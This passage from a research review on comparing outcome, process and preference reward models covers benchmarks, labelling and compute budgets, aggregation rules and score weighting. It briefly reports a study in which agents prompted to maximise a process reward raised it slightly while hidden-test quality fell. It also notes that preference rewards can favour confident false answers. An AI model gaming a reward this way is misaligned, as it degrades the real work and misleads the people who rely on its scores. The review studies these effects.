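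They tried five kinds of reward and several ways of dividing the budget. The table gives the highest accuracy for each reward on 500 questions, half from GSM8K and half from MATH. The last column is the share of the budget spent on learning in the run that did best on its own reward.

| Reward | Best accuracy | Share spent on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 70.8% | 72% |
| Final answer plus format rules | 69.8% | 72% |
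| Partial credit by rules | 70.2% | 72% |
| Cheap imitation of a PRM | 70.8% | 45% |
| Real PRM | 71.4% | 44% |

The real PRM's lead over the final-answer reward is three questions out of 500. With few random seeds and small gaps, the five rewards are effectively tied. This is probably the fairest of the three direct comparisons, because it counts the PRM's own computing toward the budget. It gives developers little reason to prefer process rewards for final-answer accuracy in mathematics, though a larger compute budget or harder problems could change that. GRPO drew only two answers per prompt here, so the final-answer reward gave no signal whenever both were right or both were wrong.

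The order also depends on how the trained policies are graded. Wilhelm and Kao used the same judge to score the reasoning of policies trained with three of the rewards. The best scores were 0.780 for partial credit by rules, 0.767 for the imitation PRM and 0.761 for the real PRM, which is the reverse of their order by accuracy. These differences are small, but the best division of the budget also depended on the measure. Judge scores tended to be highest with a moderate number of updates, while accuracy was often highest with more.

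### Higher rewards without better results

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) compares process reward with final results for agents that build models from tabular data. Before penalties, the process reward gives 55% of its weight to predictive performance, 15% to planning and 30% to the quality of the code and procedure. A hidden test then measures the finished model's performance. Two sets of prompts instructed the agents to maximise the process reward, and the experiment did not train their language models.

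Process reward rose by 0.003 with one set and 0.014 with the other, while quality on the hidden test fell by 0.050 and 0.039. For comparison, the best ordinary setup scored 0.754 on that test. The rise in reward is tiny, so this is weak evidence of successful gaming. But the fall in quality shows that attention to the reward can harm the work even when the reward mostly measures performance. Training could make the problem better or worse, since it would reinforce whatever raised the reward.

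Within a task, higher reward usually went with higher hidden-test quality. The correlation was positive in 9 of 10 tasks, and the average rank correlation was 0.30. Tsymbalov and colleagues therefore use the reward as a signal for correcting work on one task, never as a substitute for the final test.

### Labels return at the end

Comparing trained policies removes the need for a common label, but someone still has to grade the policies. If a program checks only final answers, the test doesn't measure whether a PRM improved the policy's reasoning. DeepMind's two policies with nearly equal final-answer error but very different reasoning error would score almost the same. If people choose the answers they prefer, the test favours a reward model trained on such choices.

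*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also warns that when human approval is used for both training and testing, the two tend to fail together. If people reliably prefer confident answers, even false ones, a preference reward model learns to reward confidence, the policy becomes more confident, and a new group of people rates it as improved. An ORM trained on an answer key might produce a more truthful policy that these raters score lower.

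The same paper warns that indirect evaluation is noisy, and that it is unclear how much the results depend on the algorithm, the policy's architecture, the compute and other training settings. A single winning run is therefore evidence about a reward model only in that training setup. A different reward model could do best for a developer who uses another policy or a weaker drift penalty.

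## What a fair comparison would require

No benchmark published by late 2026 appears to score outcome, process and pairwise reward models on the same items, with labels suited to each type of model. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of evaluators that plan and use tools, lists six benchmarks for reward models and verifiers. Four use only pairs of answers, one uses only single answers and one uses only solutions divided into steps. Liu and colleagues catalogue many more, but they also separate tests for outcome models from tests for process models.

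RewardMATH comes closest to covering all three types, because preference reward models, PRMs and generative judges all scored the same ten solutions to each problem. But its labels record only which solution is correct, so a PRM gets no credit for finding a wrong step.

Tests of computer-use agents have gone furthest in combining different kinds of labels. *CUARewardBench* labels outcomes and a few actions per recording. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced CUAStepBench, in which people judged the outcome of each run and marked all 5,634 executed steps as correct or incorrect. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) already tests its process rewards on both benchmarks, but neither benchmark has preference labels.

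The table lists the main tests covered so far. An ORM can enter RewardBench only on prompts that have a final answer.

| Test | Item | Label | Metric | Types that enter without conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | two answers | which is better | accuracy | ORM, preference model, pairwise judge |
| RewardBench 2 | usually four answers | mostly correctness | accuracy | ORM, preference model |
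| RewardMATH | ten solutions | which is correct | accuracy, reciprocal rank | ORM, preference model |
| ProcessBench | one solution | first wrong step | F1 | PRM |
| PRMBench | one solution | each step | weighted F1 | PRM |
| CUARewardBench | one recording | outcome, some actions | accuracy | ORM for outcomes, PRM for actions |
| CUAStepBench | one recording | outcome, every action | F1 | ORM for outcomes, PRM for actions |
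| Best-of-N | N answers by one policy | final answer | accuracy | ORM, preference model |
| Policy training | a trained policy | depends on the final test | score on that test | ORM, PRM, preference model |

### Shared solutions with three kinds of label

A joint test could start with problems that have an answer key. Several policies would generate solutions to each one. A program would check the final answers, one group of people would mark every step, and a second group would choose between pairs of solutions to the same problem. The groups should be separate because someone who has just marked the steps will probably choose with those marks in mind.

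The labels will sometimes disagree, as they do on solutions B and C to the bill-splitting problem, and such pairs need separate results. When all three labels favour the same solution, as with A and C, every type of model has the same target, so their accuracies are directly comparable. Results on the other pairs show which label a model follows, and a model shouldn't lose points for following the label it was trained on.

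The choice of items can also favour one model. For CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues ran SeekJudge with larger teacher models and kept the tasks where its verdict on the outcome was uncertain. This makes the test harder, but it selects tasks that are hard for one system in particular. A random sample would avoid this. The test solutions also have to be new to every model. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results for this reason.

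### One backbone, five models

All the models should start from the same backbone and learn from the same solutions, as in Lee and colleagues' comparison. Five models would be enough to separate the main differences between the types:

- an ORM;
- a PRM;
- a Bradley-Terry model trained on correct/incorrect pairs;
- a Bradley-Terry model trained on people's choices;
- a pairwise judge trained on people's choices.

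| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| ORM and PRM | labels on answers or on steps |
| ORM and Bradley-Terry on correct/incorrect pairs | the loss |
| The two Bradley-Terry models | correctness or preference |
| Bradley-Terry on people's choices and pairwise judge | reading one answer or two |

None of these five models would write an assessment before giving its score. Generative versions, which do, could form a second set, so that nobody mistakes the benefit of written reasoning for the benefit of a label. *Agent-as-a-Judge* also recommends separating results by the evidence a judge can access. A judge that can run code, for example, has information the others lack.

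A single model can also produce both step and outcome judgements. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generative model that marks every step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct, but rewards only the outcome prediction. Comparing its two outputs would remove any difference in backbone, but it wouldn't measure the value of step labels because the model never trains on them.

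### Equal solutions, equal labelling cost or equal compute

"The same amount of training data" can mean at least three things. Training every model on the same number of solutions shows how much each kind of label adds per solution. Giving every model the same labelling budget is more useful to a developer who has to pay annotators, and equal compute suits a developer whose main limit is hardware.

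Step labels cost more partly because there are more of them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* gives averages of 7.1 steps per solution in ProcessBench and 13.4 in PRMBench. The following prices are invented and assume ten steps per solution. A language model drafts the step labels and a person corrects them, so the labels require both compute and money. One unit of compute is the amount needed to generate one solution.

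| Invented prices | Labelling | Compute for generating, labelling and training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label, one solution | $0.01 | 4 units |
| Step labels, one solution | $2.00 | 16 units |
| Preference label, one pair | $1.00 | 8 units |

With these prices, the three rules lead to very different training sets.

| Rule | Solutions for the ORM | Solutions for the PRM | Solutions for the preference model |
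|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 solutions each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 (5,000 pairs) |
| $4,000 of labels each | 400,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 (4,000 pairs) |
| 64,000 units of compute each | 16,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 (8,000 pairs) |

The PRM has as much data as the ORM under the first rule, 1/200 as much under the second and a quarter as much under the third. But the second rule ignores compute. Generating and training on 400,000 solutions would take 1.6 million units of compute, 25 times the budget in the last row. If people marked the steps without a model's help, all three kinds of label would need the same compute per solution, so equal compute would mean equal numbers of solutions.

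*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses two of these designs to study preference labels. One pair of datasets represents a setting where labels from a language model are much cheaper than human ones, and another keeps the sample size fixed to isolate the effect of noise. The choice of design matters because cheap labels may be poor. The language model agreed with people on only 68% of 155,577 pairs of answers.

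The main comparison should train each model on the same number of solutions, because this is the only one of the three comparisons that doesn't depend on this year's prices. Ideally, researchers would train each model on several amounts of data, such as 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 solutions, and publish all the results. Developers could then compare the models using their own prices, at least within that range.

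### Conversion rules and cut-offs fixed in advance

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how much the aggregation rule can affect which solution is selected when the step scores stay the same. It compared the product of a solution's $K$ step scores with their geometric mean, the $K$th root of that product, which removes the automatic penalty for extra steps. With a Qwen PRM and 32 solutions per question, the two rules picked different solutions for 121 of 500 GSM8K questions and 216 of 500 MATH questions.

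Accuracy was nearly the same with the product and the geometric mean. Both gave 447 correct answers on GSM8K, and on MATH the product gave 372 and the geometric mean 369. Checking only final answers would therefore miss most of the difference between the two rules, but also grading the reasoning might reveal it.

Published comparisons often choose rules after seeing the results:

- *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* tried several ways of turning the scores of outcome-trained models into verdicts on steps.
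- *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses the cut-off with the best F1 on each test set.
- *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) reports each judge's best result if it can work in more than one format, such as rating answers singly and comparing them in pairs.

Choosing the rule with the highest measured accuracy favors models that have several rules over models that have only one. Suppose three rules are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 2 points. The best of the three will, on average, look 1.7 points better than it is. In practice the bias would be smaller, because all three rules use the same scores and their errors would be correlated.

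Researchers should choose every rule and cut-off on a separate set of problems and publish the choices before the test. Any labels used to calibrate a Bradley-Terry model should count towards its labelling budget. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step grading on difficult open-ended mathematics, already uses a fixed cut-off for process reward models.

Pairwise judges also need a published scoring rule. Hu and colleagues left them out of their RewardBench 2 results because they considered the test incompatible with pairwise models by design. *Open Rubric System* (2026) tests one anyway. Its judge compares the correct answer with each incorrect one in both orders, which takes six comparisons for an item with three incorrect answers. An item counts as a win if the correct answer beats all the others, a loss if it loses to any of them, and a tie otherwise. A pairwise judge's score therefore depends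 on how much credit a tie gets.

### Several policies, domains and lengths

A reward model may do well only on answers that resemble its training data. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which randomly replacing some words in the answers cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. They also note that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured steps than Qwen models. A PRM trained on Qwen solutions could therefore outperform other reward models when the test solutions come from Qwen but not when they come from Llama. The joint test should include solutions to the same problems from several policies, some unrelated to the backbone.

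A fair comparison should also cover several domains and report results by solution length, because Lee and colleagues found that how well PRMs did relative to ORMs varied with both.

Reporting every combination would be expensive. Four policies, five domains and three length bands make 60 groups. At 200 solutions per group, the test would need 12,000 solutions with human step labels, about 3.5 times as many as ProcessBench has. Even then, an accuracy of 70% in one group would have a standard error of 3.2 points. Reporting each factor separately is more practical. If a test the size of ProcessBench were divided evenly among five domains, the standard error for one domain would be about 1.8 points at the same accuracy.

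### Inference cost

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* combines quality $Q$ and cost $C$ in a single measure of a method $m$ relative to a baseline $b$:

$$\mathrm{RelEff}(m\mid b)=\frac{Q_m/C_m}{Q_b/C_b}.$$

Dividing accuracy by cost is a reasonable way to compare methods of similar quality, but it can mislead when quality differs. Suppose the baseline picks the better of two answers 60% of the time at a cost of 1, and another model does so 80% of the time at a cost of 4. By this measure, the more accurate model is only a third as efficient as the baseline. A coin toss would score higher than both, because it is right 50% of the time at almost no cost.

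A fair test should report accuracy and compute separately. Compute should include the text a model reads and writes and, for a pairwise judge, the number of comparisons. In best-of-N, the test should also run each system at several total compute budgets, because a developer whose reward model uses less compute can use the rest to generate more answers.

### Ranking, locating errors and training a policy

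These three uses need separate results because success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Even two tests of ranking can give conflicting results. Liu and colleagues cite rank correlations from −0.4 to 0.4 between best-of-N results and scores on pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench.

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* found that judges that were good at choosing among finished answers also tended to be good at guiding a search step by step. It recommends testing judges on finished answers instead, which takes fewer resources, except in work specifically on process-based judging. That seems sensible for search, but it can't replace a test of whether a model finds the incorrect step in a solution.

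Training results are the hardest to interpret. Pan and colleagues point out that the effect of a reward is mixed up with the effects of the algorithm, the training data, the way it was labelled and the sampling method. The joint test should hold these constant and repeat each training run. When Wan and colleagues repeated runs with computer-use agents, success on test tasks had a standard deviation of about 2 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so even a gap of 5 points could be due to chance. Eight runs per reward model would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

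It is tempting to average the three results, but the weights can decide the winner. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Ranking | Locating errors | Training | Equal weights | Weights 60/10/30 | Weights 30/10/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 80 | 40 | 72 | 64.0 | **73.6** | 71.2 |
| PRM | 70 | 66 | 68 | **68.0** | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| Preference model | 76 | 34 | 80 | 63.3 | 73.0 | **74.2** |

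Each model comes first under one set of weights. Switching from equal weights to the weights in the last column reverses the ranking.

Weights also affect published results. Malik and colleagues weight RewardBench 2's six domains equally, which puts Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) ahead of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (78.4). Weighting the domains by their number of prompts instead gives Gemini 80.4 and Skywork 84.4. Neither weighting is wrong. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) deliberately emphasises planning. Its score averages seven parts, four of which test planning, so planning makes up 57% of the score.

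An average can also hide a serious weakness. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well reward models' internal states distinguish six qualities of an answer, including correctness and harmlessness. FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B averaged 76.4 and 76.2 on the easier version of the test, but scored 83.2 and 67.3 on harmlessness.

### What about open-ended writing?

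A test built on answer keys leaves out much of what people use chatbots for. A note declining a wedding invitation, for example, can't have an outcome label, so a good result on the test would be weak evidence that a reward model can judge such notes.

For open-ended writing, the useful comparison is between preference reward models and pairwise judges. Developers can train both on the same human choices, test them on the same pairs, then train a policy with each and ask people which policy's answers they prefer. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports in groups of two, three and four. Most open models can't process more than two such reports at once, so its generative judges are more powerful proprietary models. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of processing reports together from the benefit of a stronger model. Shorter texts would allow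 both types to use the same base model.

Some tasks fall in between. In *Hard2Verify*, people mark the steps of a solution, and the label for the whole solution comes from those marks, so researchers can compare whole-solution and step grading without an answer key. A program can check whether an essay avoids the letter u, but an ORM trained on that label would learn only to predict whether an essay follows the rule.

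### Do models with different jobs need a common score?

Liu and colleagues advise developers to choose a benchmark that matches the type of reward model and its intended use. On this view, a process reward model and a preference reward model are hard to compare directly because the first checks individual steps for errors, while the second judges the response as a whole.

This is a good argument against one overall score, but the jobs overlap. A developer can use any of the five models to choose among 16 solutions to a mathematics problem or to train a policy to solve such problems. In both cases it makes sense to ask which model gives the best result for the same budget.

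Fewer models can be meaningfully compared on locating errors. These are process reward models, general-purpose models that check a solution step by step, and outcome-trained models with a published rule for turning their scores into step verdicts. A pairwise judge that only chooses between whole answers has no result to report, so its entry should be blank. A zero would count as a failure at a task it wasn't built to do.
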